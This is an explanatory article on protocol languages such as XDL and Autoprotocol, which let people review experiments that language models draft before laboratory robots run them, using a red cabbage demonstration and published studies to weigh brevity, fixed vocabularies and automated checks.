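# Protocol languages as a human-reviewable layer between language models and laboratory robots

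## From a model's text to a moving robot

A protocol language is a formal language for describing laboratory experiments. It has a small vocabulary of operations, such as adding, heating and stirring, that a scientist can read and a program can parse. Examples include XDL, the Chemical Description Language, which chemists use with a modular synthesis robot called the Chemputer, and Autoprotocol, a language for biology from the company Transcriptic. These languages are appealing partly because one written procedure can, at least in principle, run on different machines. They also let people review experiments written by language models. The model drafts the experiment in the protocol language, a person reads the draft, and the robot moves only after the person approves it.

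A protocol is the ordered steps, materials and conditions of an experiment, in any form. A protocol file describes one experiment in a protocol language. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce new text in reply to a request, including text that looks like a laboratory procedure. A laboratory robot is a machine that handles materials under software control, such as an arm that lifts and pours, or a liquid handler, which moves measured volumes between the small wells of a plastic plate. A cloud lab is an automated laboratory that runs experiments for people who submit them over a network and may never visit it.

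### What one instruction omits

In *Errors are Useful Prompts*, Skreta, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2023) had a robot arm carry out almost exactly this request: add 40 g of red cabbage solution to a beaker, add 10 g of baking soda, and stir for 10 seconds. The pigment in red cabbage turns blue when it meets a base such as baking soda, which makes this a popular classroom demonstration. The arm had a gripper for the vessels and worked with a weighing scale, a magnetic stirrer and a camera.

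A person would simply do it, but the software behind the arm needs several facts that are missing from the sentence. The first is which beaker to use, since a bench may hold three. *ORGANA* (2024) uses a separate language model query to match a user's phrase, such as "main exp beaker", to an official name, such as "experiment_beaker". The software also needs the positions of the beaker, the cabbage solution and the soda, and a way for the arm to reach each one without knocking over the others. To measure forty grams, the arm has to pour over a scale and stop in time, and powder pours differently from liquid. The request gives a stirring time but no stirring speed. A magnetic stirrer works by spinning a small bar inside the vessel, so the beaker must stand on the stirrer and somebody must have put the bar in. The beaker should also be clean and big enough.

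Only some of these gaps matter to the chemistry. A chemist cares whether the beaker was clean, because a trace of yesterday's vinegar could spoil the colour change, but not what angle the arm's elbow reached. A protocol language records the details that matter to the chemist and leaves the arm's movements to other software. *BioMARS 2.0* (2026), on a robotic system for biological experiments, describes a similar division. The system has a catalogue of 13 laboratory actions, each with its own details (container, reagent, volume, well), while separate lower-level routines control the arm's movements, lid handling and the mechanics of pipetting. Some details, such as stirring speed, could go on either side, and whoever designs the language has to decide.

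### The direct route and the protocol-file route

People usually supply the missing detail. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States use a robot called Big Kahuna to study battery materials. According to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments*, setting up one experiment on it can take weeks, because a scientist who knows the experiment and an engineer who knows the machine have to refine the steps together. A language model can take over much of this translation in one of two ways.

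On the direct route, the model writes robot code, a program or command list for one particular machine. A typical example is a Python script for the OT-2, an Opentrons liquid handler. *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025) describes Coscientist, a chemistry assistant built around GPT-4 that worked this way. It wrote code for an OT-2 and, when something failed, used the error to debug the code. The model does everything in one piece of text, from interpreting the request to choosing machine commands.

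On the protocol-file route, the model describes only the experiment. A verifier, software that checks the file against stated rules, returns a list of errors for the model to correct. A compiler then turns the corrected file into commands for a particular machine. It follows fixed rules, so the same file on the same set-up gives the same commands. For the Chemputer, the compiler reads the XDL file together with a description of how the platform's parts connect. In the red cabbage experiment, a planning program replaced the compiler. It worked out the arm's movements by combining the XDL file, which contained no information about the arm, with the camera's view of the bench.

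Alampara and colleagues classify laboratory automation by when decisions are made, borrowing the distinction between compiled and interpreted programming languages. In compiled automation, the whole protocol becomes low-level instructions before anything runs, while in interpreted automation the model decides each step as results come in. This distinction only partly overlaps with the one between the two routes. If a model writes a complete OT-2 script and a colleague reads it before it runs, the automation is compiled, but it still belongs to the direct route because the colleague is reading robot code.

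Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LabCompiler*, argue that when a model interprets the science and writes the device commands in the same pass, its errors are hard to locate. Suppose a script puts 10 µL of dye into a well that should get 100 µL. The model may have misread the protocol, or it may have read it correctly and called the wrong pipetting function, and a reader of the script has to work out which. *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026) describes another problem, "execution hallucination", in which a model produces commands that don't match how the equipment behaves, for instance in the order of liquid-handling steps or the use of pipette tips. To address this, it proposes a rule-based translation step between the model's text and the device.

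Protocol languages also have drawbacks. Language models have seen far more Python than protocol code because Python is much more common on the internet. Skreta and colleagues found that GPT-3 could not produce valid XDL until they included a description of the language in the prompt. A compiled protocol file also cannot adapt if a pump clogs or a reaction runs long, so a person has to step in or compile again. Alampara and colleagues see hybrid systems as a compromise, since these fix the plan for each run and let the model revise it between runs.

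### Where approval sits, and what it covers

On the direct route, a reviewer reads the script, perhaps after a simulation that runs the commands in software without the physical machine. On the protocol-file route, the natural time for review is after the verifier has passed the file and before the compiler starts. The reviewer then approves a text that the robot never receives, and has to trust the compiler to translate it correctly.

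Neither route includes human approval by default. The pipeline of Skreta and colleagues goes from the verifier to the planner to the arm without it, which is reasonable for materials as harmless as cabbage and baking soda. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a command-line layer between AI agents and laboratory instruments, where a laboratory can add an approval step for riskier actions. The agent drafts a protocol, explains what the hardware is about to do, and waits for a person to approve it before anything moves, heats up or consumes a sample.

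Approval can also cover much more than one experiment. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an agent choose which samples to measure in a screen of reactions that make an organic dye. The researcher approved the limits of the whole campaign once (objective, method, injection volume, number of injections, permitted wells) and separately enabled execution. The agent then needed no approval for individual measurements, and it submitted 13 wells during one stretch of eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher. The software did refuse an injection that the agent requested before execution was enabled. But about 20 minutes after approving a limit of 20 injections, the researcher wanted every well measured and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was made directly in the campaign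 record, outside the approval process. The change did no harm, and the researcher had the authority to make it. Still, an approval is only as reliable as the link between what the person approved and what runs afterwards, for a single protocol file as much as for a campaign.

A reviewer who approves an experiment vouches that it is the right experiment, the one the scientist meant, that the materials and conditions are safe, and that the machine can carry it out. Software is weak at the first check because, as Li and colleagues point out, valid code can faithfully carry out a scientifically invalid procedure. Safety depends on using the right bottle as well as the right amount. To judge whether the machine can do the job, the reviewer must know that the equipment exists, that the beaker holds the volume, and that the stirrer reaches the speed. As the weeks of discussion at PNNL illustrate,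 this knowledge is often split between people, and a chemist who is sure about the baking soda may not know what the gripper can lift.

The easiest part of review to hand over to software is checking whether the machine can carry out the instructions. In an example from Alampara and colleagues, a model calls for 1,000 mL of solvent on hardware that holds 100 mL, an error that a check can flag before anyone reads the file. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a simulation that enforces similar limits on container volume, clearances and shaking speed before execution, along with a table of chemicals that must not be combined. Ren and colleagues' software confirms that a command exists and that its inputs have the right type and range, but they state that it does not certify chemical safety.

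### Why a mistake costs more here

A programmer who ships a faulty version of a website can usually restore the old one, and programmers routinely find faults by running the program. In a laboratory, each run uses up materials. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, notes that a false sentence from a model is undesirable, while a wrong command to a physical laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard. Ren and colleagues add that the state of the hardware changes over time, so a command that was fine in the morning may be wrong after someone has moved a rack. Language models are fluent in the language of procedures but have no built-in awareness of physical limits, a weakness that *Safe-SDL* (2026) calls the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap".

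Failures that raise no alarm are probably worse for science than obvious ones. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists sample mix-ups, contamination and ambiguous instructions among the things that can invalidate a sound plan without any alarm. If the file for the cabbage experiment points to the sugar jar instead of the baking soda, the arm still pours 10 g of white powder, the stirrer still turns for 10 seconds, and every command reports success, but the liquid stays purple. A person at the bench might notice the label. Traditional laboratory safety assumes that such a person is present, as *Safe-SDL* observes, but in a cloud lab the scientist who ordered the experiment is somewhere else. Reading the protocol beforehand may be the last time anyone who understands the experiment looks at it.

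According to *PRISM* (2026), standard simulators catch syntax errors in robot scripts written by models, but physical failures persist unless the software also simulates the robot's surroundings. King notes that each step between design and result can fail separately, so a compiler can translate a valid design incorrectly, or a robot can receive the correct command and drop the beaker. A human reviewer can't catch either failure by reading the protocol file, however carefully.

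### The claim for a compact, standard file

The case for protocol files as a safeguard depends on the claim that reviewers approve good experiments faster and catch bad ones more reliably when they read a compact file in a standard language instead of robot code. This claim is plausible, and it combines three different causes.

The obvious advantage of a protocol language for a reviewer is shorter text. Li and colleagues use the instruction to add 100 µL of blue dye to every occupied well of a plate. Their software first represents it as a single operation on 17 wells, then expands it into 17 separate transfers, and later converts those into code for a device. A reviewer would much rather read the single operation, but would have to trust that "occupied" picked out the right 17 wells, which the expanded form would show. Brevity alone is also not enough, because an English summary of a Python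 script is shorter still but may differ from what the script does.

Li and colleagues' system has a fixed vocabulary of 26 action types, so a reader who learns them knows every action that can appear at that level. In Python, a function named `add_soda` can do anything its writer put inside it, so a conscientious reviewer has to read its code. However, a fixed vocabulary cannot express operations outside it, and the reader must know what each word covers. If "add" does not include stirring, a file that looks complete may leave undissolved soda at the bottom of the beaker.

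Automated checks run before a person reads the protocol spare the reviewer from looking for missing quantities or undefined beakers. They could also do harm if a reviewer sees a clean report, assumes the software has already checked the protocol, and reads less carefully. Such checks are not unique to protocol languages, since robot code can be tested in simulators.

The three causes can be separated in practice, and a laboratory deciding what to adopt would want to know which one accounts for most of the benefit. If it is the checks, a better simulator for Python scripts might serve as well as a new language. If it is brevity, a good library of short robot functions might be enough. Only a fixed vocabulary really needs a protocol language, and reviewers get its full benefit only if they see the same vocabulary repeatedly. That is far from assured at present. *BioMARS 2.0* has 13 actions,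 Li and colleagues have 26, and Alampara and colleagues find no universally adopted standard, so a scientist who has learned to read one laboratory's files may have to start over at the next.

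## XDL, the chemical description language of the Chemputer

XDL comes from Leroy Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow, which also built the Chemputer, a robot made of ordinary laboratory equipment (flasks, a filter, a hotplate) joined by pumps, valves and tubing. The X stands for the Greek letter chi, the first letter of the Greek word for chemistry, and some papers write the name as χDL. An XDL file is plain text in XML, a general-purpose format that uses labels in angle brackets to mark what each piece of text is. People can open it in any text editor and parse it in any programming language.

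### The red cabbage experiment as a file

The body of an XDL file has three parts: the hardware, the reagents and the procedure. The procedure is a list of steps, each with a name, such as Add, and properties, such as the vessel and the amount. XDL had 44 top-level steps when *A universal system for digitization and automatic execution of the chemical synthesis literature* (Mehr, Craven and colleagues, 2020) described it in full. The red cabbage instruction needs only two of them, Add and Stir. One way to write it is below, though the spelling differs a little between versions of the language.

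```xml
<XDL>
  <Synthesis>
    <Hardware>
      <Component id="beaker" type="reactor"/>
    </Hardware>
    <Reagents>
      <Reagent name="red cabbage solution"/>
      <Reagent name="baking soda"/>
    </Reagents>
    <Procedure>
      <Add vessel="beaker" reagent="red cabbage solution" mass="40 g"/>
      <Add vessel="beaker" reagent="baking soda" mass="10 g"/>
      <Stir vessel="beaker" time="10 s"/>
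    </Procedure>
  </Synthesis>
</XDL>
```

Only six of the sixteen lines carry information about the experiment. The other ten open and close the parts.

The Component line declares a vessel, names it "beaker" and classes it as a reactor, XDL's word for a vessel in which materials mix and react. The line doesn't give the vessel's volume or its place on the bench. The two Reagent lines list the reagents the procedure needs. Every step refers to vessels and reagents by these names, so a program can easily check that each name in the procedure also appears in the lists above it.

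The steps run in the order they appear in the file. Each Add line puts the material next to its mass, so a chemist can quickly compare the two amounts. Only about 4 g of baking soda dissolves in 40 g of water at room temperature, so more than half the powder will end up as sediment. This is fine for a classroom demonstration but would matter if a later step pumped the liquid through narrow tubing. The Stir line still lacks a speed. The person writing the file can add one as another property; otherwise the robot's software has to supply a value. The Add lines also don't specify whether the stirrer runs while the powder goes in.

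To run the experiment warm, the author would add a HeatChill step with a vessel, a temperature and a time, for instance 40 °C for 5 minutes. The same step is used for heating and cooling, because the direction depends on the vessel's starting temperature.

Some steps cover much more work than these. Recrystallize, for example, purifies a solid by dissolving it in hot liquid and letting it come out again as the liquid cools. The software expands this one step into heating, stirring and cooling, and assigns the recrystallization time to the cooling. A reader who does not know this could mistake it for the heating time. The vocabulary is at least small enough to learn. According to *Robotic Modules for the Programmable Chemputation of Molecules and Materials* (2023), the Glasgow group carried out around 8,500 operations on the Chemputer with only 22 different steps.

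### The machine as a separate graph

The first Chemputer programs consisted of hardware commands. Mehr and colleagues describe translating a synthesis into such commands by hand as slow and error-prone. It required programming skill and detailed knowledge of the robot, and the resulting program ran only on that robot. Other manufacturers and research groups had their own instruction sets, with no shared meaning. The group therefore moved the chemistry into a file that uses vocabulary like that of a chemistry paper's methods section and contains no hardware details.

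The separation works because batch chemistry, in which materials react in a vessel, follows a regular pattern. Hammer, Leonov and colleagues (2021), in *Chemputation and the Standardization of Chemical Informatics*, divide this pattern into reaction, workup (the first clean-up of the mixture), isolation and purification. In a longer synthesis, the product of one round becomes the starting material of the next. The researchers chose batch over flow chemistry, in which liquids react as they move through tubes, because a continuous process is harder to divide into discrete steps.

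A second file describes the platform as a mathematical graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). The nodes are the pieces of equipment, and the edges are the routes by which material moves between them, such as a tube or the path of a robot arm. A node can also hold details such as the device's network address and temperature limits. For the cabbage experiment, the graph would have nodes for the beaker, the stirrer, the bottle of cabbage solution and the jar of soda.

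The compiler matches the vessels and reagents in the XDL file to the nodes of the graph and produces a third file, which runs only on that platform. If the platform lacks something the procedure needs, the compiler reports what is missing. It also adds operations that chemists would not usually write down. On the Chemputer, most liquids travel through a shared line of pumps and valves called the backbone, so the compiler schedules rinses to stop one liquid from contaminating the next. It picks the rinsing solvent using rules about which chemicals are compatible.

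Mehr and colleagues leave it to the chemist to make sure that the real set-up matches the graph. Even with a correct XDL file and graph, the cabbage experiment will fail if somebody has put the sugar jar where the baking soda should be.

### From published prose to twelve syntheses

Most chemical procedures exist only as prose, so Mehr and colleagues wrote SynthReader, a program that translates written procedures into XDL. They used fixed rules rather than machine learning because they knew of no large collection of procedures labelled with the actions and details a robot needs. Fixed rules are feasible because chemists write their methods in a repetitive, almost mechanical style.

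SynthReader begins by labelling the parts of the text, such as reagents, volumes and temperatures. It has 16,582 patterns for this, most of which a program generated from smaller handwritten fragments. One pattern, "a solution of X in Y", would match "a solution of baking soda in water". No list can contain every reagent name, so SynthReader combines a database of common names with a simple statistical classifier. The classifier uses the two-, three- and four-letter sequences in an unknown phrase to estimate whether it names a chemical, since letter combinations in chemical names differ from those in ordinary English.

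SynthReader then matches common sentence structures to work out which action applies to which material, and converts the actions into XDL steps, filling in missing details as it does so. For example, procedures that call for reflux, which means boiling the mixture while the vapour condenses and runs back into the vessel, often give no temperature. SynthReader tracks which liquids are in the vessel and takes a temperature from a built-in table of physical properties. A reviewer cannot tell from the number alone whether a temperature in the file came from the paper or the table.

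Mehr and colleagues tested SynthReader on 42 published procedures, both as printed and after revising the text, and measured how much of the wording they had to change. They warn that no such program will translate everything correctly and that its output "cannot be blindly trusted". *Verification and execution of the scientific literature via chemputation* (2026), also from Glasgow, reports that many procedures translated into XDL by language models still contained syntax errors or lacked steps.

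Chemists correct the result in an editor called ChemIDE, which displays each step as an English sentence with certain editable words. In "Dry contents of reactor for 1 h", for instance, the user can change the vessel and the time. Any change directly updates the underlying XDL file, which the user can also open. A fixed template generates each sentence from the step itself, so if the template is correct, the sentence always matches the step, which is not guaranteed for a script and its English summary.

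Mehr and colleagues think that ChemIDE makes it trivial to spot mistakes. That may hold for a wrong temperature, which is visible on the screen. A missing step is harder to spot because the remaining steps can still read well without it, so the chemist has to compare them with the original text. Their benchmark measured the translator's accuracy, not how many of its mistakes a chemist would find.

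With these tools they ran 12 published syntheses on the Chemputer. They fed in the published text for lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, without changes, and the robot produced it in 53% yield, meaning 53% of the theoretical maximum. For Dess–Martin periodinane, an oxidizing reagent, they joined the translations of three separate papers and obtained 52% overall. A five-step synthesis of AlkylFluor, which attaches fluorine to other molecules, gave 23% overall, an average of 75% per step. They also ran a procedure on a different robot in their laboratory, which had its own instruction set. That robot could not heat or filter, so only some XDL files would run on it.

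The 12 syntheses show that a printed procedure can be turned into a product, but they don't give a success rate because the researchers picked the examples. A larger survey comes closer to one, though it involved no experiments. SynthReader processed 523 of 559 procedures from *Organic Syntheses*, a journal of tested methods, without a fatal error. Mehr and colleagues estimated from the output that a platform with the six most basic modules could run about 60% of the 523. That estimate covers only the equipment needed, and a procedure processed without a fatal error can still be translated incorrectly.

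### A database of files that have run

A translated XDL file may be complete and still fail in the lab. In *Digitization and validation of a chemical synthesis literature database in the ChemPU*, Rohrbach, Šiaučiulis and colleagues (2022) built a database that marks each entry as translated, validated or failed, so a user can see whether anyone has made the compound with that file. They translated 103 reactions into XDL, chosen to cover the common types of organic chemistry, and ran 53 of them on seven Chemputers, with yields and purities comparable to the published ones.

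To validate an entry, the researchers ran the file and measured the yield and purity of the product. If the result was poor, they changed the file and ran it again. The database keeps the earlier versions with their results, including runs that ended in a blocked tube or an emulsion, a mixture of two liquids that will not separate. Many of the procedures came from *Organic Syntheses*, which prints a method only after independent chemists have repeated it. Some still needed further development before the robot could run them well.

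Rohrbach and colleagues explain that writing a procedure in XDL provides a definite place for information the prose left out, but does not supply that information. Someone writing the cabbage file can enter a stirring speed, but XDL does not help them choose a good one.

For a reviewer, the validated entries may be more useful than the language itself. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest extending an entry by swapping the starting material and adjusting a temperature or time while keeping everything else the same. A reviewer could then start from the few changed lines, but would still have to consider the unchanged ones, because a time that was right for one material can be wrong for another.

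### One file, two laboratories, four robots

Rohrbach and colleagues expect anyone who runs a validated file on compatible hardware to get identical results. Rauschen, Guy and colleagues (2024), in *Universal chemical programming language for robotic synthesis repeatability*, tested this between laboratories in Glasgow and at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver. Both laboratories had a Chemputer. Glasgow also had an Opentrons liquid handler, and Vancouver had a Kinova robot arm. The study covered seven reaction steps leading to three final compounds, with around 50 lines of code per reaction.

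Their cleanest result concerns a building block for larger molecules. Vancouver developed the procedure and obtained a 59% yield. Glasgow ran the file without changing the reaction conditions and also got 59% on the first attempt. While working with the file and the graph, the Glasgow chemists then noticed that some product stayed behind in a separate flask of drying agent that the liquid passed through. They replaced the flask with a cartridge in the tubing, and the yield rose to 71%. Vancouver repeated the improved version and got 72%.

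This is some of the best evidence that people can review XDL, because somebody read a procedure closely and found a fault in it. Rauschen and colleagues point out that in a published paper, a phrase like "the organic layer was dried" would have hidden the fault. But this is a single case, the readers were experts in the same system who had already run the procedure, and they found an inefficiency rather than a danger. Rauschen and colleagues also credit the file and the graph together with revealing the fault. A person approving only the XDL file might have missed it, since an extra flask is hardware.

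Another synthesis was harder to transfer between the laboratories. The first Vancouver files for it included manual work, such as moving tubes, transferring solids and crystallizing the product by hand. Glasgow merged three files into one and automated the crystallization. Vancouver then got yields of 45% at one stage and 82% at the next, while Glasgow got 88% and 47%. The combined yields were similar, at about 37% and 41%, because the differences at the two stages largely cancelled out. Rauschen and colleagues attribute these differences to the different crystallization methods. A chemist crystallizing by hand adds just enough solvent and judges the amount by eye, whereas XDL at that time required a fixed volume.

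A portable file can still include steps that some machines cannot perform, such as adding solids. Even in the automated version, a person had to add one solid to the reactor by hand. A Chemputer with the same setup could pump the red cabbage solution, but someone would have to add the baking soda.

The researchers tested XDL on different kinds of robot using a simple reaction that needed only the steps Add, Stir and Wait. The Kinova arm had previously run the reaction from a Python program, which only people who knew Python well could modify. After the researchers connected XDL's steps to the arm's existing functions, they ran the reaction from an XDL file and converted 83% of the starting material. A larger batch on the Vancouver Chemputer reached complete conversion, and the Glasgow Chemputer gave a 93% yield. The Opentrons robot then applied the procedure to five different starting materials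 and made the expected type of product from each.

So the same procedure gave the same product on different machines, but in different amounts. The hardware actions could also differ: an Add step might run as several pipette draws on one robot and as a pump stroke on another. With volatile liquids, the Opentrons software wets the pipette tip first, even though the file doesn't specify it. Someone also has to write an interface between XDL and each new machine before any file can run on it.

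Rauschen and colleagues also see it as a benefit that people can run a file without a deep understanding of the chemistry, which would let non-chemists make materials they now have to buy. This helps with sharing proven procedures, but it is a problem when XDL is used as a safeguard, because the same people could approve a file without understanding it.

### How universal is XDL?

Two 2026 papers from the Glasgow group go further and present XDL and the Chemputer as universal, in a sense taken from computer science. The papers use "chemputation", by analogy with computation, to mean running chemical code to make a substance. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a table of rules. A system that can imitate any Turing machine is Turing complete and can in principle carry out any calculation that an ordinary computer can.

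Older XDL files were mostly fixed sequences of steps. Gahler, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer*, added a Measure step, which compares a sensor reading with a stated value and stores the result as true or false, so that later steps can depend on it. They had a Chemputer with three pumps, five valves and a camera imitate a Turing machine, using a row of vials as the tape and orange, blue and green liquids as symbols. The robot completed a standard test in which a small set of rules writes six ones in a row, and it correctly added 5 and 3 in binary.

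In the cabbage experiment, a Measure step after stirring could check whether the liquid had turned blue and stop the run if it had not. This would reveal the mix-up with the sugar jar, at least before anyone used the liquid for something else.

Conditions and loops, however, make a file harder to review. A person can read a plain list of steps from top to bottom and know what will happen. A file with conditions describes several possible experiments, and a file with a loop can describe an experiment of unknown length. Gahler and colleagues note that no general method can determine in advance whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and they recommend supervisory limits such as time-outs. XDL has also gained blueprints, reusable blocks that work like functions in programming. *Reaction blueprints and logical control flow for parallelized chiral synthesis* (2024) presents them as the stage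 of chemical programming after the basic language. A blueprint shortens a file, but its reader has to look up the block to know what one line will do.

Cronin, Pagel and Sharma (2026), in *Chemputer and chemputation*, reduce all laboratory operations to four: adding matter, removing matter, adding energy and removing energy. The cabbage experiment, for example, adds matter twice and then adds energy by stirring. They use this scheme to offer a proof that a Chemputer can, in principle, make any stable molecule that a chemist could isolate, provided it makes enough perfect copies to detect.

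Cronin and colleagues' proof that chemputation can reach every target compound comes close to assuming its conclusion, because they define target compounds as, among other things, accessible by chemputation. They also assume that each compound has a simpler precursor and a reaction leading from it to the target, which a chemist usually spends months trying to find. The proof also requires error correction at every step, much of which they describe as future work. The limitations they list include gaps in chemical knowledge and the difficulty of building hardware that can switch between so many processes.

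The same paper's practical evidence is more modest but more convincing. Cronin and colleagues analysed 117 synthesis routes that had run on their platforms, at temperatures from −45 °C to 140 °C, and found that the number of XDL steps grows roughly in proportion to the number of reactions. Two single reactions took 13 and 18 steps. This suggests that a reviewer would need about three times as long to read a three-reaction synthesis as a single reaction. They also report that XDL has run on at least 12 platforms, in their own laboratory and those of collaborators.

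That leaves little evidence from people without a stake in the language. Manufacturing Chemist's *Chemify founder publishes three papers validating Chemputation platform for automated drug discovery* (2026) identifies Cronin as founder and chief executive of Chemify, a company that sells this approach, and the 2020 paper declares a patent on the system. Alampara and colleagues, writing from outside the group, value XDL's structure and the chance to check a procedure before it runs. But they describe Python as the de facto language for laboratory protocols, and they consider coding expertise necessary for writing in formal languages, a requirement the Glasgow group built ChemIDE to avoid.

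### What a reviewer can and cannot see

XDL lists the reagents in one place, gives each amount next to its material, and puts the steps in order, so a chemist can easily find the things they would ask about first. The rest of the information about a run is spread over several places, as in the cabbage experiment.

| Detail | Where a reviewer would find it |
|---|---|
| Materials, masses, order of addition, stirring time | The XDL file |
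| Stirring speed, and stirring during the additions | The XDL file if the author wrote it there, otherwise the platform's defaults |
| The jar or bottle that supplies each material, and the limits of the equipment | The graph |
| Pump speeds, arm movements, rinses between liquids | The platform's software and the compiled commands |
| What is actually in the jar, and how pure it is | The bench |

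The second row probably causes the most trouble, because a blank property looks the same whether the author considered it unimportant or forgot it. Hammer and colleagues list stirring rate and addition rate among the details that published procedures usually omit, so these properties will often be blank in a file translated from prose. Two robots may then fill them with different values. This hardly matters for baking soda, but a reaction that gives off heat can behave very differently when the reagent is added over one minute instead of thirty. A laboratory could require authors to write out such properties whenever they affect the result, though this would make the file longer.

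It is harder to judge whether rinses should be hidden. Mehr and colleagues see a benefit in letting chemists think about the synthesis as they would at the bench and leave the cleaning to the software, and writing out every rinse would make the two Add lines that matter harder to find. But if the tubing held vinegar before the cabbage solution, a reliable colour depends on a thorough rinse, and the reviewer approves the XDL file without seeing any rinse.

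## Autoprotocol and other protocol languages for biology

Biologists tend to run dozens or hundreds of small reactions side by side in the wells of a plastic plate, whereas chemists often work with one flask at a time. A common plate has 96 wells, in eight rows lettered A to H and twelve numbered columns. Most steps move a few microlitres of liquid from one well to another, so even a simple experiment can need a very long protocol file. Transcriptic developed Autoprotocol to send these experiments to its cloud lab, and later made it an open standard. *Wet Lab Accelerator* (Bates, Berliner and colleagues, 2017) describes Autoprotocol's design goals, which include a small set of operations that people can easily understand and that other laboratories could also run.

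### Containers and instructions

Autoprotocol uses JSON, a general-purpose text format that stores data as labelled values inside braces and brackets. The two main parts of a file are "refs", which declares the containers, and "instructions", which lists the operations that act on them.

Each ref either identifies a container the laboratory already holds or requests a new one of a certain type. It also specifies what happens to the container after the run. According to the Python library's documentation, Autoprotocol (2021), the protocol's author must choose a storage condition (room temperature, two kinds of cold storage or 37 °C) or have the laboratory discard the container, and the library rejects a container with neither. Written procedures rarely cover this because the person at the bench decides, but in a cloud lab nobody at the bench knows whether the scientist still needs the plate.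 A reviewer should therefore check the refs as carefully as the volumes, since a plate marked for discarding may hold the only copy of a sample.

People usually write a short Python program that uses the library to generate the JSON file, rather than typing it by hand. The program below, which follows an example in the documentation, moves 50 µL of dye from well A1 of a plate to well B4 and then stores the plate in the cold.

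```python
from autoprotocol.protocol import Protocol

p = Protocol()
plate = p.ref("dye_plate", id="ct1dye0001", cont_type="96-flat", storage="cold_4")
p.transfer(source=plate.well("A1"), dest=plate.well("B4"), volume="50:microliter")
```

In the format that the documentation shows, the library turns this into the following file.

```json
{
  "refs": {
    "dye_plate": {
      "id": "ct1dye0001",
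      "store": { "where": "cold_4" }
    }
  },
  "instructions": [
    {
      "op": "pipette",
      "groups": [
        {
          "transfer": [
            {
              "from": "dye_plate/0",
              "to": "dye_plate/15",
              "volume": "50.0:microliter"
            }
          ]
        }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The Python program produces a protocol file and contains no commands for a particular machine, so it is not robot code in the sense used so far. A reviewer still has to decide whether to read the program or the protocol file.

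### Which of the two would a biologist read?

Most biologists would probably choose the Python. It takes four lines instead of 24, and it uses the well names printed on the plate. In the JSON, A1 is 0 and B4 is 15, because the file numbers the wells row by row, starting from zero. A reader can work this out (row A takes 0 to 11, so B1 is 12 and B4 is 15), but an error is hard to see because a wrong number looks as plausible as the right one. If the file had 14 instead of 15, the dye would go into B3.

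The JSON gets much longer with more wells. Bartley, Beal and colleagues point out in *Building an Open Representation for Biological Protocols* (2023) that Autoprotocol can address only one location at a time, so an operation on a whole plate has to name every well. At five lines per transfer, adding dye to all 96 wells would take 480 lines of JSON, while the Python would need a two- or three-line loop.

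However, the laboratory receives the JSON, which cannot contain loops or functions. A Python program can calculate a volume in one place and use it in another, so the reader has to work out what the program will produce. The JSON also shows values that the program leaves out. In one documentation example, the Python call for a heating step gives no sample volume, but the library adds a volume of 10 µL to the output. Other settings can be missing from both versions. A short program in Autoprotocol's introduction seals and spins a plate, with a comment cautioning that the program leaves some settings to the vendor's defaults, much like a blank property in XDL.

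Neither text specifies that the liquid is dye. The word appears only in the plate's name, which the author could have chosen for any reason. An Autoprotocol transfer identifies a liquid by its source well rather than by reagent, as an XDL step does, so a reviewer needs a separate record of what well A1 holds. The library lets authors attach properties to a container, and a laboratory could require them to record the contents there.

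The order of the instructions can also mislead a reviewer. According to the 2021 documentation, the laboratory need not run them in the order listed, as long as each one waits for the steps it depends on. Bates and colleagues describe Autoprotocol as a linear series of operations, which is accurate in that it has no branches. An author who needs two steps to happen close together has to add a time constraint in a third part of the file. For example, if a dye fades in the light and has to be measured within a minute, a reviewer who sees the measurement listed directly below the transfer cannot assume that it will follow immediately.

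The documentation also suggests how easily people overlook a difference between the two versions. It prints Python calls next to the JSON they should produce, and some of the pairs disagree. In an example for a machine that moves liquid with sound, the default droplet size is 25 nL in the Python but 25 µL in the JSON, a thousand times more. In another, the ideal gap between two steps is 30 seconds in the Python and 5 minutes in the JSON. Probably somebody typed the output by hand or updated only half of the example, and the library itself probably works correctly. But the mistakes stayed in short examples that people read to learn the language.

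### A drag-and-drop layer above Autoprotocol

Bates and colleagues, at the software company Autodesk, concluded that many biologists would read neither version. They saw the lack of a visual interface as a large barrier to using cloud labs, especially for scientists who do not program. Their web application, the Wet Lab Accelerator, lets a user build a protocol by dragging operations such as transfer, mix, incubate and spin into a list. Each step shows its containers in different colours to reduce mix-ups, and the user clicks on wells to choose the source and destination. In the dye example, the user would see two marked wells on a drawing of a plate instead of the number 15. Before a run, the application highlights missing information and estimates the cost.

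The application's graphical editor uses a second language, Omniprotocol, which has loops and variables that Autoprotocol lacks. The application translates Omniprotocol into Autoprotocol, which Transcriptic's software then translates into machine instructions. Users can download a protocol in either language, but only the Omniprotocol file restores the editor as they left it. Omniprotocol started as a convenience for the application's programmers and became the format in which users store and share their work.

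Bates and colleagues show the same protocol as a picture and as 13 lines of Python, and they call the picture easy to read, understand and modify without coding experience. That is likely, at least for small protocols, but they did not measure it. Their only test was a routine experiment at Transcriptic that put a standard piece of DNA into laboratory bacteria. It showed that each translation step from the picture to the result worked. They planned to improve the interface by watching researchers use it.

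With this design, a reviewer approves a picture that two translators convert into instructions for the machine, and a fault in either translator could change the experiment. Bates and colleagues foresaw one source of such faults. Transcriptic kept changing its hardware and its language, so the application could become out of date.

### English printed from the code

In *Biocoder* (2010), Ananthanarayanan and Thies had earlier tried to solve the readability problem with ordinary English. BioCoder is a set of C++ functions. The user writes a protocol as a program, and BioCoder prints the steps in English, with a list of materials and a diagram of how the steps depend on each other. A program that measures dye into a tube and then adds water would print something like "Measure out 100 µl of blue dye into a tube. Add 400 µl of water."

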